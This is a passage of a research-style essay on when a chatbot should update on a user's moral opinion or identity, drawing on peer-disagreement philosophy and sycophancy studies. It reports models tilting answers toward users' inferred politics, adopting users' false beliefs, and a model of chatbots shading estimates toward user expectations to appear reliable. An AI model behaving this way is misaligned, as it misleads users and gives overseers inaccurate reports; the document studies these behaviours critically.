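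The user's opinion isn't certain in advance, because 40% of people would have said something else, but Barnett shows that even an unpredictable opinion can be worthless as evidence. Chad, who is taking a logic exam, tosses a coin and copies Anna if it lands heads and Beth if it lands tails. Anna and Beth are each right 90% of the time, so Chad is too. But someone who has already seen Anna's and Beth's answers learns nothing about logic from Chad's, only how the coin landed. A random user's opinion on a much-debated question is similar, with the whole population in place of Anna and Beth, and the model learns only which of its many possible users is talking to it.

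Even if users think for themselves, rather than copying as Chad does, their agreement may add no evidence. Barnett gives a case in which nobody copies anyone. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from how it moves its head, and millions of other people can tell from how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An outsider should consider the two answers equally likely, even if each of the millions discovered their method alone, because the millions were certain in advance to agree with one another.

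This also limits what a model can learn from the size of a majority. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) sets out the usual argument that a group deciding by majority can be more likely to be right than its members are individually. If millions of people condemn an act because they share a religion or had similar upbringings, their number is much weaker evidence that the act is wrong, and one more person with the same upbringing adds nothing.

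Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that dependent opinions often count. On her view, someone who adopts another person's opinion after checking it, or after checking that the person is reliable, provides some support for it, while anyone who merely parrots it is irrational and so was never a peer. Barnett agrees that checking matters but thinks prediction explains why. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad copies her answer but has an even chance of catching any mistake. Because he might have disagreed, his agreement raises the probability that the answer is right from 0.83 to about 0.91. Agreement from a student as reliable as Beth who worked independently would raise it to 0.96.

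Most people get many of their moral views from parents, friends or a religion. If a user learned as a child that promises to parents are sacred and is only repeating it, their opinion gives the model very little evidence that the view is right. It gives some independent evidence if the user has wondered whether the rule applies to a parent who no longer recognizes the house, and could have decided that it did not.

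The chatbot's own answer can also make the user's opinion less independent. Barnett suggests asking how likely a person was to be persuaded by a bad argument. If chatbots can make weak arguments sound convincing, a user who reads one and replies "I agree" gives little evidence that it is right. The care-home user read the case for "permissible" and still said "wrong", which is more surprising and so probably better evidence.

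### Actual and merely possible disagreement

If a model can foresee that some users will disagree, it may seem strange for a real user's disagreement to matter. Kelly points out that actual disagreement can be an accident, which raises a similar puzzle about people, and *Persistent disagreement* suggests that we should consider possible peers too. But a peer could nearly always disagree, so giving weight to every possible disagreement would leave us with hardly any opinions.

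Barnett and Li, in *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*, solve this by treating opinions as a statistical sample. They imagine a warehouse of coins with a claim on one side and its denial on the other, each weighted to land on whichever is true. We learn nothing from realizing that a coin *could* land on the denial. But if a tyrant vaporizes every coin that is about to land that way, and we know how many he destroyed, we should count them even though they never landed. By the same reasoning, after Kelly's tyrant executes everyone on one side of a dispute, the survivors should count the opinions of the dead.

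On this account, how much opinions should count depends on how they were selected. A sample is good to the extent that an opinion's chance of being selected doesn't depend on which side it is on. Even actual disagreement can come from a bad sample. Suppose a million equally good students take a test, each with a 90% chance of getting a question right, and the teacher searches the papers for a hundred who disagree with you. Those hundred should not worry you, but you should worry if you ask the student in the next seat and they disagree.

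Now suppose the teacher had already posted the full results, with 900,000 students for your answer and 100,000 against. The student in the next seat would be one of a known 100,000 and no longer a reason to worry. A model is in roughly this position on a familiar moral question. It could invent a thousand imaginary users who say "wrong", but they would not be evidence, because it chose them for their opinion. Its knowledge of how many real people say "wrong" is evidence, and it makes the next such person unsurprising. So Kelly is right that it makes no difference which opponents we happen to meet, although opposition does matter, as conciliationists claim.

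A model learns about public opinion from text that may misrepresent how opinion divides. People who publish their views on abortion, for example, probably hold stronger ones than people who don't. Users' replies are also a biased sample, since people are more likely to reply to an answer they dislike. That doesn't weaken what any one user says, but a developer who collected only the replies would greatly overestimate how common disagreement is.

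### Abortion and the care home

The already-counted argument is strongest for questions such as whether abortion is permissible. People have debated this publicly for decades, and a user who says only "I think it's wrong" is very unlikely to know a relevant fact that nobody has written down, so the model should barely change its view. Changing so little also avoids what Lackey (2010), in *What should we do when we disagree?*, calls the "Many against One" problem, in which a conciliationist gives a single dissenting peer too much weight even though many other peers share the conciliationist's original view.

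The argument is much weaker for the care home. Many people have written about whether adult children may break such promises, so the model may be able to predict how readers of the user's message would divide. But nobody has written about this parent, and the user is not just another reader of the message. Suppose that 60% of readers would say "wrong" whatever the truth. Suppose also that the user judges as a random reader would half the time, and otherwise responds to something they have noticed but not mentioned, which leads them to the right answer 80% of the time. The probability that they say "wrong" is then

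- 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 if the move is wrong
- 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 if it is permissible.

The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, and the model should go from 0.7 to about 0.57. All of that shift comes from what the user knows and the readers don't. Once the user had described everything relevant, the ratio would stay above 1 only if the model had reason to think the user a better judge than most people, and one sentence about a care home is hardly enough to show that. (Information about which group a user belongs to raises separate problems.)

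### Could any well-read person ignore disagreement?

An obvious objection to the already-counted argument is that it would also let anyone who has read widely refuse ever to change their moral views again. They know that many people reject those views, so they could tell every opponent that they had already allowed for such disagreement.

The best reply is that the argument works only for people who really have allowed for the disagreement. Vavova compares two groups of 100 peers. If all we know is that they divide evenly over a question, we should move toward having no opinion on it. If 70 agree with us and 30 don't, we may be more confident, and meeting two or three of the 30 should not make us agnostic. Suppose a well-read person knows that thoughtful people divide evenly over abortion but is still 95% sure of their view. Unless they have some independent reason to trust their own side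 more, the argument implies that they should be much less confident even before they meet an opponent.

It also doesn't excuse anyone from taking account of disagreements they could not have foreseen. When two friends get different shares of a restaurant bill, neither has read about how other people did that sum, so both should still become less confident in their answers. The same applies when someone who shares nearly all of our moral outlook unexpectedly disagrees with us. We may have known how the public divides but been wrong about how people who think as we do would divide. New arguments can still give us reason to change our view too, because their strength doesn't depend on how many people accept them.

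People can easily believe they have taken an opposing view into account when they have only heard of it. This mistake would be easier to detect in a model. Researchers could ask the model to predict how people divide on a question and compare the prediction with a survey. They could then tell it that opinion divides differently and see whether its credence changes. If it predicts the division well but its credence never changes, it has not counted those opinions, and it needs some other reason to give the user's opinion no weight.

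## Why does learning who the user is differ from learning what the user thinks?

Suppose the care-home user never gives an opinion. They describe the parent, the illness and the promise, add "I am a conservative Catholic", and ask whether the move would be wrong. Another user asks about the same situation but adds "I am a liberal from Portland". A chatbot might well lean further toward "wrong" for the first user. The users' identities generally can't justify that difference, although differing opinions could justify a small one.

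To treat the first user's identity as evidence, the model would need a likelihood ratio. This is the probability that someone asking this question would be a conservative Catholic if the move is wrong, divided by the same probability if the move is permissible. Who asks depends on whose parents have dementia, who made such a promise and who uses chatbots. If 5% of the people who ask are conservative Catholics, that share is the same whether or not the move is wrong. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, so the model should stay at 0.7. The same goes for the liberal from Portland. Asking at all may be a faint sign that something about the move is troubling, but that sign is the same for both users.

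A user's identity suggests which answer will probably please them. If the model associates conservative Catholics with taking promises to parents especially seriously, it can predict that the first user would prefer "wrong". When a user states an opinion, honest updating and accommodation both push the answer toward that opinion, so either could explain a shift. An identity alone provides no evidence to update on, so a changed verdict is much more likely to be accommodation.

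The user's identity may also be evidence of what they care about. A good adviser might suggest that the Catholic user talk to a priest or look for a home with a chapel, which changes the advice but not the verdict. Identity can also be evidence about the facts of the case. Perhaps conservative Catholics more often have several siblings who could share the care, which would make the promise easier to keep. A model could shift very slightly for that reason, but it would do better to ask about siblings, and the shift should disappear if the user turns out to be an only child.

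### The view of the user's group

Learning that the user is a conservative Catholic adds no evidence about whether the move is wrong. Catholics belong to a tradition that has thought about promises and parents for centuries, and if most of them would condemn the move, their shared view could be evidence that it is wrong. But the model had information about that view before this user arrived, so the 0.7 should already include whatever weight the view deserves. If the model had lacked that information, learning that the user is a conservative Catholic would not have supplied it.

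The group's view should also count equally for every user. A doctor who learns that most cardiologists advise against a drug should stop prescribing it to any patient the advice covers, not only to those who are cardiologists. If Catholic thought gives a reason to think the move is wrong, that reason also applies when the liberal from Portland asks.

A real model may fall short of this because it doesn't use everything it has learned in each answer. The word "Catholic" might prompt it to consider an argument about promises that it would otherwise have missed, so its answer to the Catholic user could be better than its usual one. But the argument would be just as good for other users, so the model should have given it to them too.

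Moral relativists could defend giving the two users different verdicts. If whether an act is wrong depends on the standards of one's own community, knowing which community a user belongs to helps determine the answer. But the model would have to apply the same rule to communities with cruel standards. The defense also doesn't fit what most religious people believe, because they rarely think that promises bind only members of their own faith.

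### How identity changes the weight of an opinion

Who the user is starts to matter once they give an opinion, because it affects how much weight the opinion deserves. Similarly, a jury learns nothing about a car accident from hearing that a witness has poor eyesight, but it needs to know this to judge the witness's description of the car.

Suppose 90% of a group's members say "wrong" about acts like this one whatever the truth. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so a member's "I think it would be wrong" leaves the model's probability at 0.7. A member who says "fine" provides no evidence either, because the other 10% say "fine" whatever the truth. Dissent can be stronger evidence than agreement only if the members' opinions depend at least a little on whether the act is wrong. Suppose they say "wrong" about 95% of wrong acts and 85% of permissible ones. A member is then three times as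 likely to say "fine" about a permissible act as about a wrong one (0.15 / 0.05).

| How often the group's members say "wrong" | Credence in "permissible" after "wrong" | Credence in "permissible" after "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| about 90% of wrong acts and 90% of permissible ones | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| about 95% of wrong acts and 85% of permissible ones | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| about 60% of wrong acts and 40% of permissible ones | 0.61 | 0.78 |

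The first two groups would look almost the same in a survey. If 30% of such acts are wrong, members of the first group say "wrong" 90% of the time and members of the second 88%. Yet dissent should have no effect when it comes from one group and a large effect when it comes from the other. Knowing which group the user belongs to would require knowing how often its members are right, and moral questions have no agreed answers to check them against.

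Dissenters may also be atypical of their group. Someone who calls themselves a Catholic and says "fine" may have grown up in the faith and later dropped most of its moral teaching. They would then be more like the users in the last row, and after hearing their opinion the model should end up at about 0.78 instead of 0.88.

### Experience as a reason for trust

Who a user is can suggest that they judge such questions well, as when they say "I nursed people with dementia for twenty years" or "I looked after my father until he died." If a nurse is right about these questions 70% of the time and most people 60%, the model's credence should move to 0.50 when a nurse says "I think it would be wrong", instead of the 0.61 warranted when most people say it.

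Much of the nurse's advantage is factual. A nurse knows how people with dementia usually settle into a care home and what looking after them at night involves. Pearlman and Williams rely on this kind of advantage in *Why You Ought to Defer*, where they argue for a duty to defer to members of marginalized groups about their own experience. In one example, a non-binary person tells a restaurant owner that marking the all-gender bathroom with a mermaid or an alien is harmful. Pearlman and Williams think the owner ought to believe this, unless other considerations override the duty, partly because the speaker has relevant information that the owner lacks. Even pessimists about moral deference could accept that reason.

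Standpoint theory gives a more general account of how people's social position affects what they know. It grew out of Marx's claim that workers are better placed than their employers to see how employers exploit them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, its main claim is that the positions of women and other socially and economically less privileged groups can become sources of better knowledge. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, argues that nobody in the debate needs the stronger claim critics often read into the theory, that members of such groups automatically know more, and doubts that anyone ever held it. On her account, a person's social position helps us estimate how reliable a particular kind of knowledge is likely to be, and which features of the position matter depends on the question.

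Read this way, standpoint theory gives reasons to raise or lower the likelihood ratio of an opinion on a particular subject, but not to trust a whole group about everything. The nurse's experience would justify giving their opinion extra weight on dementia care, but perhaps not on abortion.

It is less clear whether experience also makes people better judges of how much something matters. In *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, Chamberlain (2024) describes teaching philosophy in an English prison and meeting a man who said it was a real injustice that he and the other prisoners had gone for years without boiled eggs. Chamberlain believed him without being given reasons, because someone who has never served a long sentence is badly placed to judge what such a loss means. Chamberlain concludes that marginalized people have an advantage in moral knowledge about their own marginalization.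 Karen Jones, who described Peter and his housemates, made the weaker claim that some people have "richer experiences with certain types of moral problems". Jones's claim is enough to cover the nurse and the former carer, who need not be marginalized.

In the care-home case, the parent has the most at stake. If experience gives people authority, people who have dementia or live in care homes have some of it, and neither the user nor the nurse can speak for them with certainty. The user's authority is greatest on what caring for this parent has been like.

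Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, warn that habitual deference lets people avoid developing the skills they need to understand others' situations. They think standpoint theory calls for including marginalized people in an inquiry, which is different from adopting their conclusions. A chatbot that followed this advice would ask the nurse what they had seen in care homes. The answer would probably be more useful than the nurse's verdict, and the chatbot could assess it without guessing how often nurses are right.

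### Identities that change the question

Sometimes a user's identity is one of the facts that make the act right or wrong. If the user is the parent's legal guardian, they may have a legal duty to put the parent's welfare before their own promise. If they made the promise as a religious vow, it may bind them more strongly. If they are a nurse, they might be able to provide care at home that others couldn't. In each case the model may change its verdict even though the user has offered no opinion, just as it would if a sister offered to move in.

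These facts concern the person who will act, who is not always the person asking. If a neighbor asked the chatbot about the guardian's decision, the guardian's duty would count just as much, and the neighbor's own religion would be irrelevant. Researchers can therefore test a model that gives the Catholic user a different verdict by having someone else ask about the same user. If the verdict changes back, the model was responding to who was asking.

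A user who says "I am a conservative Catholic" might also have a relevant fact to report, such as a vow, but the label alone doesn't show this. A model that assumed the user had special obligations would be guessing, and could make them feel bound by a duty they had never accepted.

### Discounting people because of who they are

A model that adjusts the weight of opinions to suit the speaker risks the opposite error of taking someone less seriously than it should. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, uses the term for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. In the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge rightly suspects Ripley of murder, but her fiancé's father dismisses the suspicion as "female intuition". He loses a chance to learn the truth, and he wrongs Marge as someone capable of knowing it. A chatbot would make a similar mistake if it attributed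 a daughter's unease about the care home to guilt but treated the same words from a son as a considered judgment.

Fricker does not object to every use of group information, so the 90% calculation does not necessarily commit this injustice, even though it gives a Catholic's opinion no weight because of what other Catholics would say. She thinks hearers need stereotypes as quick guides to credibility, and that some stereotypes are proper. Hearers must match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. An accurate figure could meet this standard if the model applied the same method to everyone. For example, if 90% of liberals from Portland would say "fine" whatever the truth, their agreement should not make the model more confident either.

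Accuracy may not be enough, however. Pearlman and Williams give the example of the belief that Black customers leave worse tips, which statistics might seem to support but which would still be unjust. A group figure is also a crude guide to an individual. Relying on it means treating a Catholic who has struggled with the promise for years the same as one who is repeating a rule. The best remedy is probably to ask the user why they think the move would be wrong. If they give a reason, the model can assess it directly, and the group figure no longer matters much.

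Fricker thinks that giving someone too much credibility does not usually wrong them. But she describes a man from a ruling elite whom everyone around him has always overrated. This makes him so arrogant and closed to criticism that it damages him as a knower, though no single instance was serious enough to be an injustice. A chatbot that agreed with its user every day could have a similar effect.

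### What happens when only the identity changes

In 2022, Perez and colleagues published an early set of tests of whether models give different answers to different kinds of people. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) reports that the tests combined 9 invented identities with questions on 109 philosophical topics, and 58 identities with questions on 17 political ones. The prompts included both the user's identity and the user's view, so a model that agreed might have been responding to either.

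*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) varied the user's identity and opinion separately. The researchers gave 13 models short news items on 450 American policy dilemmas, each with evidence for both sides. In one condition, the model also received a description of the user's political type, such as "Committed Conservatives". In another, it received a first-person opinion from a user whose identity it did not know. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored each response from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

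The identity alone shifted all 13 models toward the politics that people of that type usually hold. The models most affected by identity were mostly the least affected by opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. The figures below give the difference between the rightward and leftward shifts that each kind of information produced:

| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
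| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

A model that treated its users purely as sources of evidence would have a zero in the first column and usually a positive number in the second. Llama and Mistral come closer to this than Kimi, which moved a long way for a label and moved *against* the opinions that users gave. (The opinions included arguments, so they were not bare opinions.)

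Fu and colleagues also tested users whose opinions conflicted with their stated identity. When a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. Dissent from a group's usual view should count at least as much as agreement, but these models moved toward the group's view despite the user's stated opinion. The exact figures are uncertain because the three scoring models agreed less with one another when users gave both an identity and an opinion.

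The instructions may explain part of these shifts. The model was told that it was providing an analysis for a user with the background described, which it could reasonably have taken as a request to tailor its answer. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) used a lighter cue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, putting a single sentence before each survey question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 questions in their pool that most divide Democrats from Republicans.

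| Who was asking | Share of questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats' answers |
|---|---|
| nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models gave nearly the same answers to an academic researcher who stated no political identity as to a user who gave no introduction, so they were not just reacting to any introduction. If identity alone is no reason to change an answer, all the rows should have been the same.

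Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. On 30 especially divisive questions, the models picked the answer Democrats prefer for the progressive 87% of the time and for the conservative 19% of the time. The models could evidently predict which answer would please the person asking, and their own answers moved in the same direction. This supports accommodation but doesn't prove it, because a model's stated reasons may not match the process that produced its answer.

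The sentence might also have worked as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, partly because the models that began furthest to the left moved furthest to the right. That pattern is weak evidence for their view, because if the models were all answering like conservatives, those that started further left would also have moved further.

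A user's ideology affects models' answers much more than race, gender, age or education does. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, invented 2,700 users who differed in these five characteristics and followed each description with the same survey questions. On a five-point scale, the answers given to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and between 0.83 and 1.48 for six models with downloadable weights. After allowing for the other characteristics, ideology explained between 10% and 37% of the remaining variation in each model's answers, while each of the other four explained less than 2%.

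*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two models that had a record of the user's earlier interactions. The user's demographics did not significantly affect how much the models mirrored the user's political perspective. Mirroring increased by a quarter to half a point on the rating scale when a model understood the user's political views very accurately from the record.

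So models seem to respond mainly to the opinions they can infer from an identity. Learning that the user is liberal would probably affect the care-home answer much more than learning that they are from Portland. This makes the shift look more like updating on testimony, but an opinion inferred from a label adds no evidence, because it comes from what the model already knew about liberals, and this user may not share it. But an opinion the user expressed in an earlier conversation may count as testimony if it bears on the question.

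Another possibility is that any personal description makes a model more agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) controls for this by comparing the user's own profile with that of someone who differs in age, gender, occupation, politics and race. If both profiles had the same effect, the model would not be fitting its answers to a particular person.

Most of this evidence concerns political questions, on which labels predict people's opinions fairly well. Labels probably predict less about what someone thinks of a promise to a parent, so a model may have less to accommodate. But a shift caused by identity is harder to notice. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, the scoring models rated 18% of ordinary responses as treating one side as the only defensible one. This rose to 38% when the user stated an opinion, but only to 30% when the model was given only the user's identity.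 A user who mentions being Catholic may therefore get a slanted answer that looks balanced, and will not see what the user from Portland was told.

Leaving out the user's identity doesn't guarantee a neutral answer. When Törnberg and Schimmel gave no identity, the models still picked the Democrats' preferred answer as the one the asker wanted 75% of the time. Asked to describe the asker, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses. The chatbot's initial 0.7 in the care-home case might also be partly fitted to an imagined user. If it then gives the Catholic and the liberal different credences on the same facts, at least one of those credences must be mistaken, but we can't assume that the one it gives an anonymous user is correct.

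## How can an update be told apart from an attempt to please?

A single conversation can't show whether the care-home chatbot weighed the user's opinion or just went along with it, so researchers rerun the conversation with one thing changed. They attribute the opinion to someone else, tell the model that the user won't see the answer, or vary how well the opinion is supported, and then compare how much the model's answer shifts.

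### Changing who holds the opinion

If a model treats an opinion as evidence, it should give the opinion the same weight whether the user or an equally good judge holds it. Atwell and colleagues ask models for a probability under three conditions. In the first, the model learns a relevant fact but nobody's opinion. In the second, a third party holds an opinion based on that fact. In the third, "I" replaces the third party's name, so the opinion is the user's. The moral questions come from a collection of short stories, including one in which Donald asks to borrow a computer game from his friend John for a few weeks. The models also forecast how conversations end and judge what is socially acceptable in different countries.

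They measure shifts in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

*extra shift for the user = log odds after the user's opinion − log odds after a third party's opinion*

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the same as adding the logarithm of that ratio to the log odds. The shift in a model's log odds is therefore the logarithm of the likelihood ratio it implicitly assigned to the user's opinion. If the user is right 60% of the time, their opinion should shift the model's log odds by about 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 1.5), whether the model starts at a probability of 0.5 or 0.95. Shifts can therefore be compared between questions on which the model is undecided and those on which it is nearly sure.

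| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Extra shift for the user's | Extra shift when asked five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.523 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 0.350 |

Every model shifted more in response to the user's view than to the third party's. In the care-home case, Claude Haiku 4.5's extra shift would lower a credence of 0.7 only to about 0.69, while Llama 3.2 1B's would lower it to 0.42 and reverse the verdict. But Llama's extra shift falls by more than two thirds when the researchers ask it each question five times, with some randomness in its answers, so for a very small model the result depends heavily on how they measure its credence.

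The user gives a reason with the opinion, saying "I believe that" the action is moral "because" the fact is true, whereas in the condition without an opinion the model is told only the fact. The shift when a third party holds the opinion therefore mixes the effect of the opinion with the effect of presenting the fact differently. Comparing the third party with the user is cleaner, since only the speaker changes. Atwell and colleagues pool their three tasks, so we can't tell from their figures whether models favor the user more on moral questions than in the other tasks.

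Other experiments have found the same gap. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), seven models were more sycophantic, by 13.6% on average, when the opinion was in the first person ("I") than when it was in the third ("they"). Shapira and colleagues found that newer models adopted a wrong answer more often when users said they believed it than when users said a friend did.

### Is a stranger the right comparison?

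Atwell and colleagues' third party is only a common first name, chosen at random. This is a reasonable control in the story about Donald and the game, because the user knows no more about Donald than anyone else does. A view attributed to "I" should therefore carry little more weight with a model than one attributed to "Emma".

The care-home user knows more than Emma. Suppose the user is right about this question 70% of the time because they know the parent, and a stranger is right 60% of the time. The likelihood ratios are 2.33 and 1.5, so a model that weighed both opinions perfectly would move 0.44 further for the user. That model would look more sycophantic than Mistral 7B by Atwell and colleagues' measure. A fairer comparison would use someone who knows the parent equally well, such as a sister who has shared the caring.

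The control can also hide sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues expect some in the third-party condition too, because a user who mentions only one outside opinion may be hinting at their own. If the model shifts toward Emma's view because the user seems to share it, subtracting that shift removes some of the sycophancy the test is meant to measure.

Treating the user and a third party equally doesn't show that a model gives their views the right weight either. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on whichever of its own answers best fitted Bayes' rule. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.163 to 0.120, while the shift for a third party rose from about zero to 0.657. The trained model treats the two much more alike, but it still shifts by nearly 0.8 in total when the view is the user's. That would be appropriate if the user were right about 68% of the time, which is a lot to assume about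 someone the model has no information about.

### Comparing the shift with the model's own probabilities

Atwell and colleagues also test the size of the update. They ask the model how probable it is that the action is moral, and how probable the relevant fact would be if the action were moral and if it were not. Bayes' rule then gives the credence the model should reach after learning the fact. The model's Bayesian error is the difference between that credence and the one it states, averaged over many questions as a root mean square. They then check whether the error grows when the user gives an opinion. The test doesn't require agreed moral answers, because it compares the model's stated probabilities only with each other.

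The effect of the user's opinion depended on whether the model had updated too much or too little on the fact. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had updated too much, the opinion increased its error by 0.032, and when it had updated too little, the opinion reduced its error by 0.091. For Llama 3.2 3B, error rose by 0.213 in the first case and fell by 0.087 in the second. Atwell and colleagues don't count the reductions as better reasoning, because the opinion only happened to push the model in the right direction.

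The increases are less informative than they look. Atwell and colleagues calculate them for cases in which the model's credence was already too high and the user's opinion raised it further, so the error could only grow. A more serious problem is that the benchmark takes into account the fact but not the user's opinion. If that opinion deserves any weight, a model that gives it exactly that weight will be counted as wrong.

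### Changing who will read the answer

If a model changes its answer to please the user, it should do so less when the user won't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this on two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), using hard multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly on its own. They added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is C", where C was the wrong option that another model picked as most plausible. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it.

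The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions. A model that ignored the instructions would have produced this result too, so Shapira and colleagues asked the models who would receive the answer. They also gave the models a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user received the answer. The models understood who would see their answers and used that information in the side task.

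This is good evidence that the models were not tailoring their answers to whoever was reading. It is weaker evidence that approval plays no part, because the instructions in both conditions said that only factual correctness would affect the score, so agreeing with the user would not raise it even when the user was reading. The experiment shows that the models still defer when nothing rewards it, but it can't show whether the prospect of approval would make them defer more.

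A habit of agreeing can also persist after the reason for it is gone. People who have worked for years under a touchy boss may keep softening their criticism after they change jobs. Similarly, a model that was rewarded in training for agreeing with users may agree wherever a user states a belief, even in an answer the user will never see. If the model shifts equally whether or not the user will see its answer, that is evidence against it accommodating its present audience, but it may still be accommodating out of a trained habit.

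All the questions were factual, and the model may accommodate users more on moral ones. A user may welcome a correction about chemistry but could easily take disagreement as criticism after struggling with a promise to a parent. Researchers could easily run the audience test on the care-home case. They would ask the model for the probability that the move is permissible, tell it in half the runs that the user will never see its answer, and leave out the assurance that only correctness counts.

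### Leaning toward the user without a reward for agreeing

An answer might also lean toward the user's view for a reason unrelated to approval. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, analyze a company whose chatbot is less reliable on the user's topic than its advertising suggests. The user expects a certain value for a quantity, such as how much weight people lose by fasting. The chatbot starts from the same expectation, receives a noisy signal of the truth and forms its best estimate. The company wants the user to believe the chatbot is as reliable as advertised, and has decided in advance how the chatbot turns its estimates into answers.

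Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's expectation than the chatbot's own best estimate is. That estimate already gives the user's expectation its proper weight, so in theory the definition separates updating from pleasing exactly. In practice, nobody can observe the estimate directly, and a chatbot asked for it might shift that answer toward the user's expectation too.

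The first effect is to push such a company away from making its chatbot agreeable. A reliable source gives its signal more weight, so its answers depart further from what people expected. In Cheng and Reshidi's worked example, a chatbot as good as advertised moves 97% of the way from the expectation to the signal, while the actual chatbot should move only 30%. If the signal is 10 points above the expectation, the actual chatbot's honest answer is 3 points above, but exaggerating makes it look more reliable. The best policy is to report about 5.4 points above if users never check answers, and about 3.6 if they check a random quarter of them.

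Sycophancy appears when users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. A check tends to hurt the less reliable chatbot, because its estimates are usually further from the truth, so answers near the user's expectation become safer. When Cheng and Reshidi let the chance of a check rise from zero for an unsurprising answer toward a quarter for a very surprising one, the best policy pulled about 85% of the chatbot's estimates toward the user.

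If this is right, removing rewards for agreement from training would still leave an incentive to agree. The audience test would also miss this incentive, because Shapira and colleagues' models expected a grader to check every answer in both conditions. A test that could detect it would have to vary whether surprising answers attract extra scrutiny.

The theory fits moral questions only loosely. It assumes that checking an answer reveals the truth, but no user can look up whether the care-home move is wrong. Users may well examine an unwelcome verdict more closely than a welcome one, though, and so find more faults in it, which could have a similar effect. Cheng and Reshidi derive what a company would gain from such a policy but don't test whether any company's models follow it.

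### Changing the support for an opinion

A model that responds to evidence should shift its view further when the evidence is stronger. Shapira and colleagues attributed the same wrong answer to users, friends, professors, textbooks and several independent sources that agreed. They also described a source as having been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models adopted the answer more often as the stated accuracy rose, and followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a credible source favored different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's, whereas a purely sycophantic model would have adopted the user's.

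If the care-home chatbot changed its view more in response to a nurse than to someone who had never met a person with dementia, it would be taking credibility into account. Either shift could still be the wrong size, since a model could rank its sources correctly and overrate all of them.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compare a user's unsupported reply with a note that contains evidence. They gave factual questions and arithmetic problems to four small models whose weights anyone can download. When a model's first answer was right, the user replied "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer and "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. The paper calls giving in to the user "unsupported yielding" and correcting an answer because of the note "rational updating".

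| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user made the same claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17% | 54% | 40% |

The last column fits poorly with the idea that models simply favor their users. When the content of the note came from the user, introduced by "I think", all four models made less use of it. A user's claim usually deserves less trust than a reference work, so some drop is reasonable. Together with the experiments on friends and experts, this suggests that models give more weight to a credible reference than to the user, and more to the user than to an unidentified acquaintance.

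Ma and colleagues assume in their labels that a bare opinion can never justify changing an answer. But the bare opinion of someone with good judgment can justify changing a weakly held answer, so some of the yielding could be reasonable where the model was barely confident. Also, the pressure always favored a wrong answer and the note a right one, so the suggested answers differed in truth as well as in support. A model that knew the answers better would do well on both measures even if it were no better at weighing evidence. Shapira and colleagues avoid this by also testing credible sources that are mistaken and users who are right. They judge an update by the support available when the model makes it, since good evidence can point to a false answer.

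*Pander Score* (2026) uses a simpler method, screening its prompts so that the user adds no new evidence. Its deference scores range from 12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 84 for Grok-4-1-fast. The method suits long-debated questions such as abortion better than the care home case, where the user may know something the model doesn't. Only 4 of its 246 propositions are moral, and the results for them are erratic. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71 overall and −94 on the moral propositions, while Claude Fable 5 scored 19 and 59.

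### Empty reasons and open wishes

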